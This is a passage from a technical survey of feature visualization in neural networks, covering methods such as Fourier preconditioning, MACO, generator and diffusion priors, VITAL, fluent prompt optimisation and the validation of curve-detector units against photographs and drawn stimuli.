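instead of *η*∇*a*(*x*). Suppose that *A* multiplies a broad wave by 10 and a fine wave by 1, and that the activation is equally sensitive to both. An ordinary step would change both waves by the same amount. A step in the new coordinates changes the broad wave 100 times as much as the fine one, because the factor of 10 enters twice. Optimisers call this preconditioning. The sign step that attackers use has the opposite effect, adding more fine detail than the plain gradient does.

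The maxima stay where they were, because every image corresponds to exactly one *z* and has the same activation in either description. Unlike a penalty, the change of description neither rules out any image nor lowers its score. Fine detail will still form eventually if the gradient keeps pointing towards it.

A change of coordinates can still change the result, for two reasons. First, the ascent stops after a fixed number of steps, before the slow coordinates have moved far. Second, each peak of the activation has a basin of attraction, the set of starting images from which the ascent reaches it. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* explains that a change of coordinates makes some basins larger and others smaller, so the same starting image may lead to a different peak.

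It isn't clear whether Fourier coordinates help more by speeding up the ascent or by regularizing the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that ordinary ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it was very slowly approaching a similar result. Yet with all other rules switched off, the Fourier coordinates alone seemed to reduce the noise, which suggests that they also regularize. Olah and his colleagues found fair comparisons difficult because each version needs its own settings.

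Their published recipe combines Fourier coordinates with random transformations. It runs for 2,560 steps with a learning rate of 0.05, using Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate to its recent gradients. At every step, the computer performs these operations in order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the border.
2. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels.
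3. Scale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop away the padding.

### Fixing the magnitudes

This recipe works less well on newer and deeper networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used Fourier ascent to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer. On average, these images had much more energy in fine waves than ImageNet photographs. They saw no such excess in images from older networks such as VGG. They argue that slowing the fine waves is no longer enough in very deep models, where noise eventually gets through.

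Their remedy, MACO, removes the freedom to strengthen fine waves at all. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its sideways position. The phases determine where waves line up to form edges, and Fel and colleagues cite psychophysics experiments suggesting that people recognise objects mainly from phase. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a set of natural images and optimises only the phases:

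$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[a\left(\tau\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right)\right)\right].$$

Here *r* is the list of average magnitudes, *φ* is the list of phases, and ℱ⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. This halves the number of values to optimise and leaves no penalty strength to tune. The published settings use 256 steps and only two random transformations: noise of up to 0.1 per pixel value and crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average.

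Unlike Fourier preconditioning, MACO changes the maximum, because it excludes every image with the wrong magnitudes. But it doesn't exclude adversarial structure. Fel and colleagues removed the transformations from MACO on FlexiViT, another vision transformer. The class score rose from about 5.1 to 8.2 without the crops, and to 11.7 without the noise as well, while the images moved further from photographs of their class, as measured by the network's internal activations. The magnitudes stayed the same throughout, so the ascent more than doubled the score by changing only the phases.

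### Recent practice

Many researchers still combine the older rules. *SALVE* (December 2025) takes its sparse-autoencoder features from a ResNet-18, a small network retrained to recognise ten classes. It penalises total variation and squared pixel values, and at each step it pads, shifts, scales, rotates and crops the image. For one feature, round shapes emerged from the noise and then developed the dimpled texture of a golf ball.

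The paper also tests this feature without relying on the picture. The network had labelled a photograph containing a church and a golf ball as "church". When the researcher strengthened the feature's influence on the network's final weights, the label changed to "golf ball". That supports the reading, though this is an easy case because the feature comes from the last layer before the classification, where a single feature dominates each class.

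*Probing the Probes* (November 2025) uses the rules to examine its concept directions, which a simple classifier learns from images with and without the concept. Using the random transformations from *Feature Visualization*, the researchers visualized the direction for "car" in a ResNet50, and the picture appeared to contain vegetation and road. They then trained a second direction on car-free images that the first classifier had mistaken for cars. Across 148 concepts, directions trained this way still recognised the concept with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. When the researchers subtracted the second "car" direction's contribution from the first, the road and vegetation became much less prominent in the picture.

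The rules are not always enough. Szokalski and Modrzejewski combined most of them for a deeper layer of Stable Diffusion, and every ascent from random noise still collapsed into noise. They got recognisable pictures only by starting from an image the generator had produced while they amplified the chosen feature. The best settings also depended on the kind of unit. Total variation and gradient smoothing improved the pictures for raw channels, but smoothing worsened those for sparse-autoencoder features.

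### The unit or the rule

Constrained pictures may well reflect the rule more than the unit. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that synthesised images differ significantly depending on the regularizer, which effectively determines which images the search can reach. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* contains an extreme example, in which a small neural network computes each pixel's colour from its position and gradient ascent adjusts that network's weights. The pictures look like paintings made with beams of light, and their style depends heavily on how many layers the small network has, not on the classifier under study.

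Researchers also tend to choose the settings by eye. Szokalski and Modrzejewski varied one group of settings at a time and kept a change only if the pictures looked better. Judging by eye is understandable because interpretability has no accepted measure, but it favours pictures that people find convincing. Szokalski and Modrzejewski did catch one illusion by eye. One channel seemed to produce a house in the images they generated as starting points, but the same house then appeared for unrelated channels with the same random seed.

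A rule also makes it hard to tell why a feature is missing from a picture. If a picture has no fine texture, the unit may not respond to fine texture, or the rule may have removed it. Fel and colleagues concede that showing everything a model relies on, including spurious features, may require images that depart from the natural spectrum. A rule against fine detail may also hide non-robust features, even though they are part of the network's natural behaviour.

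Checkerboard patterns in the gradients seem to contribute little to how networks classify photographs. Herdt and colleagues replaced all but the first of a ResNet50's strided convolutions with smoother layers, trained to copy the originals' outputs. Accuracy fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%, but the gradients had much less checkerboard noise. Two networks can therefore behave almost identically on photographs and still differ in the noise that gradient ascent would pick up. An image without that noise is arguably a better account of the behaviour they share, but it may leave out something real about the original network. When the researchers erased the parts of an image that their importance maps ranked highest, the smoother network's maps did somewhat worse on average, possibly because the original network does depend on some pixels more than on their neighbours.

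Some of the rules may also constrain the image less than they seem to. In its abstract, *Feature Visualization* attributes many poor pictures to optimisation problems that standard techniques can solve. To the extent this is true, Fourier coordinates help the ascent reach good images sooner without favouring any image over another.

Keeping the rule fixed and changing the unit gives better evidence. In *Probing the Probes*, the transformations were the same before and after the subtraction, so they can't explain why the road faded from the "car" picture. The original direction also responded most strongly to photographs with roads and vegetation. This supports treating the contents of such a picture as evidence of what the direction responds to, though the picture may be incomplete. The same paper found that some directions for "building" depended on the upper corners of the image, possibly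 as a sign of sky, and that visualizations did not easily reveal this. Padding and random shifts, which blur the position of the image's border, may help hide such a pattern.

Stronger rules can bring a picture closer to the data. Under weak settings, the image for one of Szokalski and Modrzejewski's sparse-autoencoder features looked like a muddy crowd. With stronger transformations and a penalty that kept the image's overall statistics normal, it showed cables, which also appeared in the dataset images that activated the feature. Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that the rules helped gradient ascent escape a poor local maximum.

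Their activation figures show why the dataset images were needed. A raw channel that normally ranged from 3 to 5 reached 14.3 on a jumble of fur, eyes and paws, which they call an adversarial maximum. A sparse-autoencoder feature that normally peaked at 3 to 4 reached 10.6 on diagonal strokes, which they take as strong evidence that it detects diagonal composition. Both values are about three times the normal level, under broadly similar rules, so the values alone don't justify interpreting the two images differently. The diagonal interpretation has more support because the strokes appeared from different random seeds, and the dataset images that activated the feature shared a diagonal layout but no object or texture.

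## Constraining the image with real data

Hand-made rules capture only simple facts about photographs, such as how little fine detail they contain. Researchers can also use photographs directly, either by training an image generator on them or by requiring the synthetic image to affect the network as real photographs do. This makes the synthetic images much easier to recognise, but a convincing detail may then come from the photographs and not from the unit.

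### Searching a generator's codes

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, limited the search to images that a generator could produce. A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Theirs learned to reconstruct photographs from the 4,096 activations that each one produced in a late layer of CaffeNet, the classifier used for the unrecognisable bell pepper. Its training rewarded images that were close to the original in their pixels and in the activations they caused, and that a second network could not tell apart from photographs.

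To visualize a unit, the computer keeps both networks fixed and looks for the code

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \left( a(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert \right),$$

where *G*(*y*) is the image that the generator draws from the code *y*. The penalty, with *λ* = 0.005, keeps the code small. The gradient passes from the unit back to the pixels, and then through the generator to the code. An image of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 values but the code has only 4,096, and changing one of them can alter a whole object at once.

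Many of the results looked almost real, with whole lamps and birds instead of scattered fragments. Generators that worked from an earlier, convolutional layer produced repeated fragments again. Nguyen's team concluded that the classifier had learned the overall structure of objects, although their work on fooling images had suggested that it might learn only distinguishing parts. This conclusion holds only if the structure did not come from the generator.

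They tested this by training three new networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. For one network they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled them, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the images. The generator stayed the same and had never been trained on altered images. Even so, the visualizations for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, while those for the ordinary classes mostly looked normal.

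Another experiment examined classes whose visualizations showed only fragments, such as a school bus cut off at the edge of the picture. Only 2% of the school bus photographs in the training set showed the bus in a standard view, compared with 31% for table lamps, whose visualizations showed the whole object. Nguyen and colleagues moved the standard views from five such classes into separate new classes and retrained the network. The visualization for the new school bus class showed an entire bus, with wheels and windows. Here the fragments seem to have reflected what the unit had learned.

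These controls are good, but they only cover large, obvious properties of an image. A unit might need little more than a brown bird to activate, and the generator could still add realistic feathers. The altered networks also had the same design as the network the generator was trained to invert. The pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet, perhaps because their designs differ from that network's or because gradients travel less well through deeper networks. The generator also produced poor faces, which matters for units that detect them. Nguyen and colleagues warn in their 2019 survey that a more powerful model of images carries a higher risk of misleading pictures.

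### Matching the activations of photographs

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, raise the same objection to generators and do without one. They also stop maximising the unit's activation. Instead, they look for an image that produces the same spread of activations inside the network as a set of real photographs. The method has four steps:

1. Choose about 50 reference images. For a class, these are random training photographs of that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the patches of photographs that activate it most, with no more than one patch from each photograph.
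2. Run the reference images through the network and record the activations in a few layers, usually four or five.
3. Start from a random image and adjust it by gradient steps until the activations in each channel have a similar distribution to those of the reference images.
4. For a unit inside the network, first weight every activation by its relevance to that unit.

The third step sorts a channel's activations and matches them by rank to the sorted activations of the reference images. Suppose a channel covers four positions, its activations on the current image are 1, 6, 4 and 5, and the sorted activations of the reference images average 0, 0, 1 and 5. The position at 6 gets a target of 5, the position at 5 gets a target of 1, and the other two get a target of 0. The computer then changes the image to reduce the average squared difference from these targets, which starts at 8.5. The channel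 ends up with one strong response instead of three, so a pattern can't repeat across the image unless it also repeats in the reference images.

Sorting keeps the strengths of the responses but discards their positions in the photographs. That may be why VITAL has trouble with complicated arrangements of parts, such as an ambulance's. Görgün and colleagues also attribute the unrealistic structure of a Persian cat to the matching.

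The weighting in the fourth step reduces the influence of things that merely appear alongside the feature. Patches that activate an ear detector may also contain grass, and unweighted matching would copy both. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the detector, dividing its activation among the earlier activations that contributed to it. Multiplying each earlier activation by its share leaves the grass with little influence on the image.

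Görgün's team compared VITAL on five networks with ordinary Fourier ascent and with MACO, which keeps the strength of every wave fixed. In each pair of percentages below, the first is how often the network under study assigned the image to the intended class. The second is how often CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text, picked the right class name.

| Network | Fourier ascent | MACO | VITAL | Photographs (CLIP only) |
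|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3 / 6.7 | 29.4 / 12.9 | 99.9 / 66.6 | 69.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 15.5 / 4.9 | 9.2 / 9.3 | 99.9 / 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1 / 2.8 | 66.1 / 7.2 | 100.0 / 63.5 | 65.7 |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3 / 1.7 | 44.3 / 3.9 | 99.8 / 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0 / 10.3 | 24.9 / 17.5 | 89.6 / 56.0 | 65.8 |

Raising a raw class score can also raise the scores of rival classes, as with the hartebeest and the impala, which could explain why MACO's images scored low even on the network used to optimize them. ResNet50 gave one MACO image for "Maltese dog" a 41% probability of being a silky terrier and a 20% probability of being a coral reef.

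The network's own classification of an image is weak evidence, since an adversarial example would pass the same test. ResNet50 correctly classified 100% of the images from DeepInversion, an older method that combines a class score with summary statistics of real activations, but CLIP correctly classified only 29.9%. CLIP's result is more informative because CLIP wasn't used to make the images. Still, matching real activations makes images resemble real photographs in some of the ways that CLIP measures. An image that reproduces the activations of 50 bus photographs will tend to have their typical colours, shapes and backgrounds, whether or not the "school bus" unit depends on them. For ViT-L-16, CLIP correctly classified VITAL's images slightly more often than real photographs, so it may score images higher when they are typical of their class.

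Two further experiments show how much of the content comes from the reference images. In one, the researchers added 20 photographs of other things to each reference set. The generated images became noticeably worse, with CLIP's accuracy falling from 66.6% to 47.3%, but ResNet50 still assigned 99.9% of them to the intended class.

The other experiment added relevance weighting, which VITAL normally leaves out for classes. The unweighted image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, included the stem. With weighting, only the cap and the colouring beneath it remained. If the relevance scores are right, the stem appeared because photographs of mushrooms have stems, and the network made little use of it. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between making the image easy to understand and keeping it faithful to the network's reasoning.

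For 90 units inside ResNet50, they compared the synthetic images with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. A VITAL image activated the unit more than a random one of these photographs did about 56% of the time, compared with 26% for MACO. VITAL's images therefore activate units about as strongly as these photographs do, as one would expect from images matched to such photographs.

In the main user study, 58 participants rated how well images fitted a class name, rated how well images for inner units matched photographs that activated those units, and described other images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. But it makes its images from highly activating photographs, so it had an advantage when people compared them with such photographs. None of these tasks required people to predict a unit's response to a new image. A separate study of 42 people did test prediction,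 using partly covered photographs, and the gap was smaller. On nine inner units, people were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL and 88.9% with MACO.

VITAL is well suited to summarising the features that a network detects in common across a set of photographs, but less suited to finding something unexpected, because the matching discourages any pattern that the photographs lack. Even for units that respond to more than one kind of thing, it relies on sorting the photographs first. Channel 485 of ResNet50, for example, responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies, and the researchers separated the two by grouping the reference patches and making an image for each group.

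### Sampling from a distribution

Generators and VITAL both produce individual images. An alternative is to describe a unit by a distribution of images, some common and some rare. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues interprets gradient ascent as a crude way of sampling from such a distribution, where each step can combine a move towards a stronger response, a move towards a more typical image, and a random move that adds variety. Unconstrained ascent keeps only the first, which amounts to treating every possible image as equally natural.

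In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues turned a similar idea into a definition of what a visualization should be. Let *p*(*x*) describe how common an image is among natural images, and let *s*(*x*) be the unit's activation. They look for the distribution *q* that reaches a chosen average activation while staying as close as possible to *p*. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*q*/*p*) over images drawn from *q*, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The answer is

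$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}.$$

This follows from minimizing the divergence minus *β* times the average activation, where *β* sets how much the activation counts. At the minimum, log(*q*/*p*) equals *βs* plus a constant. When *β* = 0, the samples are ordinary natural images. A higher target for the average activation requires a larger *β*.

In a made-up example, a unit responds to shaggy fur and there are only three types of image. Photographs without fur make up about 90% of natural images and don't activate the unit. Photographs with fur make up the other 10% and give an activation of 4. Adversarial static gives an activation of 12, but only one natural image in a trillion looks like it.

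| Image type | Share of *p* | Activation | Share of *q* at *β* = 1 | Share of *q* at *β* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fur | 90% | 0 | 14.2% | almost 0% |
| Fur | 10% | 4 | 85.8% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial static | 10⁻¹² | 12 | almost 0% | 99.9% |

At *β* = 1, the weight of the fur photographs is 0.1 × *e*⁴, or about 5.5, compared with 0.9 for those without fur. Static is so rare that its weight is negligible. At *β* = 4, its much higher activation outweighs its rarity, and nearly every sample is static. The changeover comes at *β* ≈ 3.2. Unconstrained ascent always moves toward static because it ignores *p*. The formula therefore keeps adversarial images out only while *β* is small enough, and for a real network nobody knows the changeover point in advance.

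Zhou and colleagues first tested the idea on points in a plane, where they could calculate everything. The "natural" points formed four clusters at the corners of a square, and the score depended only on a point's direction from the centre. They compared the exponential formula with a cutoff that keeps every point scoring above a threshold, much as a search for top dataset examples does, and required both to reach the same average score. At an average of 7 out of a possible 8, the cutoff distribution differed from the natural one by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the exponential one by 0.51. Raising the target average by 0.08 changed the cutoff distribution by 0.035 and the exponential one by 0.019.

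The advantage in closeness was nearly guaranteed, because the formula is defined as the solution closest to *p*, though under a different measure. The advantage in stability is more useful because it suggests that searching a dataset may produce rather different examples after a small change in the threshold.

They also used the plane to compare ways of drawing samples, and found that their own sampler stayed closest to the natural distribution. But the test put regularized ascent at a disadvantage, because the regularizer rewarded points for being higher up in the plane, regardless of where the clusters lay. Their sampler used the exact formula for the natural distribution, and no such formula exists for photographs.

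### Guided diffusion on DINOv3

For real images, Zhou's team approximate *p* with a diffusion model, a generator that starts from noise and removes a little of it at each step. At every step, the model predicts the final clean image. Their method, EnergyDPS, measures the unit's activation on that prediction, calculates how to change the current noisy image to increase the activation, and adds a small change in that direction to the usual step. This requires no further training.

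*Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) had already steered diffusion by a predicted response, to make images meant to strongly activate regions of the human brain. It acknowledged that only new brain recordings could show whether the images do so.

EnergyDPS only approximates the formula. Exact sampling would need a correction at each noise level that nobody can calculate, so EnergyDPS uses the activation on the predicted clean image instead. The published version also stops pushing the activation higher once it passes a cap, which is not part of the formula. This probably helps avoid extreme images such as the static in the example.

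The main experiment used DINOv3 features found by a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. It compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt whose generated image activates the feature. On 100 randomly chosen features, the three methods reached similar average activations, between 15.3 and 16.5. EnergyDPS scored highest on two automatic measures of image quality. It led clearly on QualiCLIP (0.58, against 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer) but only barely on NRQM (6.78, against 6.75 for DiffExplainer and 4.49 for MACO).

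Four people and two AI models then judged sets of four images without knowing which method had made them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. All six gave EnergyDPS the highest average. The people's ratings averaged about 2.9 for EnergyDPS and about 2 for MACO, but the size of the gap varied widely. One person gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. The study shows that the EnergyDPS images tend to have a clearer common theme, but not that the theme is the right one, because nobody compared the descriptions with the photographs that activate the feature.

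Zhou and colleagues also replaced their diffusion model, trained on ImageNet, with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. The image quality scores fell, QualiCLIP from 0.58 to 0.48 and NRQM from 6.78 to 6.74. They reasonably conclude that a narrow generator can distort the explanation. But both scores were still above MACO's, even though the randomly chosen features presumably had little to do with faces. High image quality is therefore poor evidence that a picture shows what the feature responds to.

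Strong guidance also moves the samples away from natural images. For one feature, the researchers measured the distance between guided samples and the diffusion model's normal output. Two sets of normal output were 0.32 apart. The distance was 29.7 for guided samples with an average activation of 6.2, and 64.7 at an average of 16.2, about the level in the main comparison. Some of this distance is unavoidable, since any set of images with a common subject differs from a random mixture. Even so, a diffusion model alone can't guarantee natural images at high activations.

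Zhou and colleagues also guided samples towards both a feature and a text description of a great white shark, using CLIP to measure the match with the text. As the text guidance grew stronger, the CLIP score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content of the images changed completely, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They present this as a warning against adding outside goals to a visualization. It also shows that realistic images of very different things can activate a feature about equally strongly. Either the feature's pattern fits into many scenes, or the sampler found less visible ways to activate it, and we can't tell which from the activation.

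Sampling has an advantage over a single maximum because a researcher can vary how strongly the samples activate a feature. For one feature, weakly activating samples showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often without a ball, while strongly activating samples consistently showed a tennis ball in more varied surroundings. A single maximum would probably have shown the ball but not the court, even though the feature also responds to the court in ordinary photographs.

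Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model of natural images may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural evidence that the network uses. This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for non-robust features, which a diffusion model may not preserve.

### Fluency as the constraint on text

Researchers can also optimise a prompt to activate a unit in a language model. A prompt consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the computer can't change it by a small amount as it can a pixel. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, solved this by extending Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for attacking language models. They maximise

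$$f(t) - \lambda H(t),$$

where *f*(*t*) is the unit's activation on the prompt *t*, and *H*(*t*) measures how improbable a language model finds each token given the ones before it, on average. The language model's estimate of what is probable thus plays the same part as *p* does for images.

In each round, the computer uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens and tries 32 single-token changes to each prompt. It then keeps the best prompt for each of eight values of *λ*, which gives the researcher prompts ranging from fluent text to gibberish. With one prompt and *λ* = 0, the method is the same as the original attack.

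One neuron in the model Pythia-12B responds strongly to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". The optimised prompts included these phrases, but also misspellings such as "exmaple" and odd combinations such as "for EX'd example". Thompson and colleagues call the combinations adversarial attacks, and suggest that they work by triggering several of the neuron's detectors at once. In text, a reader can easily see that the pieces are natural and the combination is not, but in an image the two are hard to separate.

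The prompts gave an incomplete picture of the neuron, which responds to many unrelated texts at activations up to about 5 and is mainly about examples only above that level. Optimisation also lost its advantage when fluency was strictly required. For random directions in the model's activations, a search through 100 million tokens of real text found slightly stronger responses than optimised prompts of ordinary fluency produced.

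Changing one token at a time often leaves the search stuck, because an improvement may require several changes at once. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) adds two remedies. One has a language model rewrite the best prompts so far. The other keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and has a second model fill in the rest. Both balanced fluency and activation better than the original method on a benchmark that includes 205 sparse-autoencoder features.

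In another of the benchmark's tasks, the optimiser rewrites one sentence of a story to change the model's next word. In one story, economists assess a politician's healthcare plan, and the aim was to make the model more likely to call the plan "rash" than "sound". The original method produced a nonsensical sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which raised the probability of "rash" through its medical meaning. Graham and colleagues point out that such shortcuts can still be informative. This one relied on a real association between "rash" and illness, which the model had learned from ordinary text but which was unrelated to the story.

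## Checking the image against photographs, drawn stimuli and real neurons

A regularizer or a learned prior can make a visualization easier to recognise, but it can't show that the image accurately reflects what the unit responds to. Researchers have to check that using images that the ascent did not produce. They usually start by making several optimised images and guessing what these have in common. They then test the guess on photographs that activate the unit to different degrees, and sometimes on drawings in which they change one property at a time.

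### Several images instead of one

A single optimised image shows only one way to activate a unit. *Feature Visualization* gets around this by optimising a group of images together and adding a *diversity term* to the objective, which rewards the images for differing. If the term compared pixels, the ascent could satisfy it by moving the same pattern to another corner. The article instead borrows a summary of texture from style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the manner of another picture. The summary is a Gram matrix, with one entry for each pair of channels in a layer:

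$$G_{ij} = \sum_{p} F_i(p)\, F_j(p).$$

Here *F*ᵢ(*p*) is the activation of channel *i* at position *p*, so an entry is large when both channels are active in the same places. The diversity term compares the matrices of every pair of images *a* and *b*:

$$D = -\sum_{a} \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{G_a \cdot G_b}{\lVert G_a \rVert \, \lVert G_b \rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, with each matrix treated as a list of numbers. It is 1 when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, and 0 when they have no active entries in common.

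Suppose a layer has four positions and two channels, one for stripes and one for dots. An image with stripes in the first two positions might give activations of 2, 2, 0 and 0 in the stripe channel and 0 throughout the dot channel. The only non-zero entry in its matrix is then the one that pairs stripes with stripes, which is 2² + 2² = 8. Moving the stripes to the other two positions leaves the matrix unchanged, so the similarity is still 1 and the move doesn't help the ascent. Replacing the stripes with dots moves the 8 to a different entry, and the similarity falls to 0. The ascent also maximizes the unit's activation, so this replacement helps only if dots activate the unit too.

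With this diversity term, a channel in the layer mixed5a of InceptionV1 produced several kinds of balls. But the term can also add things unrelated to the unit, such as eyes, and divide a feature in unnatural ways. For the ball channel, ideally one image would show footballs and another golf balls. Researchers have got more natural divisions by grouping the training photographs by the activations they cause and optimising an image for each group. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert suspect that this approach is less helpful for understanding how the network will behave on different data.

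### Testing the guess on photographs

Channel 143 of mixed4a at first looked like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. The diversity term used in the optimization can add eyes to an image, so their presence is weak evidence that the unit responds to them. An image without eyes is better evidence that the unit doesn't need them, provided that the image still activates the unit strongly. That activation is worth measuring, because optimizing for diversity may have lowered it.

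The photograph of the spoon was the most useful of those that supported fur texture instead, because it had nothing else to do with dogs. But it matched fur in both colour and texture, so it can't show which of the two mattered. Drawn stimuli, such as a patch of fur recoloured blue and a smooth brown patch, could separate them.

The choice of photographs also matters. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, but slightly more to cats, the few photographs that activate it most may show only cats. Sampling from the whole range of activations would include the cars and also show what almost activates the unit.

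Channel 55 of mixed4e is a real mixture of this kind. In 2017, its diverse visualizations seemed to show cats, foxes and cars. Three years later, Olah and colleagues left out the foxes and added cat legs when they described the channel. Descriptions made by eye are therefore not very stable, even when the same people are involved.

The visualization shows whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so Olah and colleagues also argue that the channel does not respond to some subtle property that cats and cars share. This seems likely, but a picture can't rule out a shared pattern too faint for people to see. A better test would be to remove the fine detail from photographs of cats and cars and see whether both still activate the channel.

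### The curve detectors

The best-supported visualizations are probably those of ten curve-detecting units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. *Curve Detectors* examines one of them, unit 379, in the most detail. The researchers chose curves partly because they are easy to draw and because these units are only a few layers from the pixels, so this is a favourable case for the technique.

Optimised images for these units always showed curves, even with a diversity term. Photographs alone would have been more confusing, since many of the image patches that activate unit 379 most strongly show clocks. The unit is active on only 11% of patches. The researchers sampled patches from across its range, including the negative values that the network replaces with zero:

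| Value before the network removes negatives | What the patches show |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the visualization |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly turned or otherwise imperfect |
| Near zero | Mostly straight lines or no arcs, with some curves turned by about 45 degrees |
| Strongly negative | Curves turned by more than 45 degrees |

The response therefore fades gradually as patches become less like the visualization. People tend to assume this when they look at a visualization, but a unit could instead respond strongly to curves and weakly to something unrelated.

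Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, then sorted more than 800 patches by hand without seeing their activations. He divided them into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images without curves. The groups separated cleanly by activation. Cammarata knew what the unit was supposed to detect, so this is a less strict test than asking outside participants to predict its responses, but it shows that the unit's strong responses are to curves.

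Many patches activated the unit even though Cammarata had not labelled them as curves. To find out why, the researchers traced the activation back to the units in the previous layer that had caused it, and visualized those units. The visualizations often revealed a subtle curve. The researchers suggest that the unit detects curves better than people do, and Cammarata reports that after hundreds of patches he was seeing afterimages and could no longer trust his eyes. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on visualization, the technique under test, and the researchers looked for these curves only after the labels had failed to show them.

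Another problem is that strong responses are rare. Unit 379 is silent or barely active most of the time, and these cases are so common that they include most of the patches that count as curves. The researchers therefore measured how much each level of activation contributes to the unit's total. For example, if 990 patches give an activation of 1 and 10 patches give 99, the strong responses come from 1% of the patches but make up half of the total. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the activation of unit 379. The researchers attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake, but that share has no direct confirmation.

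### Drawing the stimuli

Photographs of curves aren't labelled with a radius or an angle, so the researchers also measured tuning curves, which show how a response changes as one property changes. They rotated photographs that activated one of the ten units. As that unit's response weakened, the response of the unit for the next orientation grew, and together the units covered every orientation. This suggests that the units detect rotated versions of the same feature.

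The researchers then drew artificial curves with different orientations and radii. The best drawings matched the curve in the visualization and raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. So a clean drawing of the right shape can produce a very high activation without a hidden pattern. The units also tolerated changes in colour, brightness and radius, and responded partially even to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius.

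Given that tolerance, the units might respond to almost any shape with the right orientation. The researchers tested this with angles made of two straight lines. An angle activated a unit when either line ran along the preferred curve, and most strongly when the angle as a whole was closest to that curve. They then rounded the corner in stages, and the peak response rose at each stage. The visualization correctly showed the unit's preference for a smooth arc, but not its weaker response to angles.

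The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift a unit's activation by several standard deviations. These changes involved only two properties of a simple drawing, so the researchers expect that an attacker who could alter every pixel would find changes with larger effects. A unit can evidently detect curves in photographs, as its visualization suggests, and still be vulnerable to adversarial changes.

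The visualizations also contain short lines at right angles to the curve, which the researchers call combing and which are still unexplained. The lines may come from wheel spokes and clock markings in the training photographs, help the network detect fur, or be a by-product of how the network builds a curve detector out of simpler units. Combing appears in several networks, including some trained on photographs of places, so it is probably not specific to one run of gradient ascent.

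Evidence from the weights strengthens the case. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out a curve-detection algorithm from the weights of InceptionV1 and rebuilt it as an artificial network. According to Olah and colleagues, the rebuilt units behave much like the originals, and later units use the curve detectors to build circles and spirals. The rebuilt network's responses did not depend on an optimised image, so they give the curve interpretation a kind of support that more optimised images could not.

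All this took months, although the researchers had expected a week. They say they understood the basics at first glance, and that a visualization and some dataset examples are usually enough to identify the main function of a group of units. A unit in the next layer shows why the photographs are needed. With drawn curves, it looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responded, confusingly, at two other angles. The photographs showed that it was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side.

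Checking single units can also miss features that no single unit represents. The tuning curves for mixed3b had gaps at some orientations, and units that respond to two curves at once partly filled them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for directions in the layer's activations, found curve detectors in one of these gaps, and tested them with the same kind of drawn curves. The paper also found that a slight difference in one normalisation layer made a popular PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 behave significantly differently from the original. Researchers should therefore make and test a visualization on the same copy of a network.

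### Showing the images to living neurons

When researchers study an artificial unit, they run the ascent on the same network they want to explain, so they can't tell from a high activation whether the image just exploits a quirk of that network. Neuroscientists can't compute the gradient of a living neuron, so they train a network to predict its responses, run the ascent on the network, and show the resulting image to the animal. If the image only exploits a quirk of the network, the neuron should not respond much.

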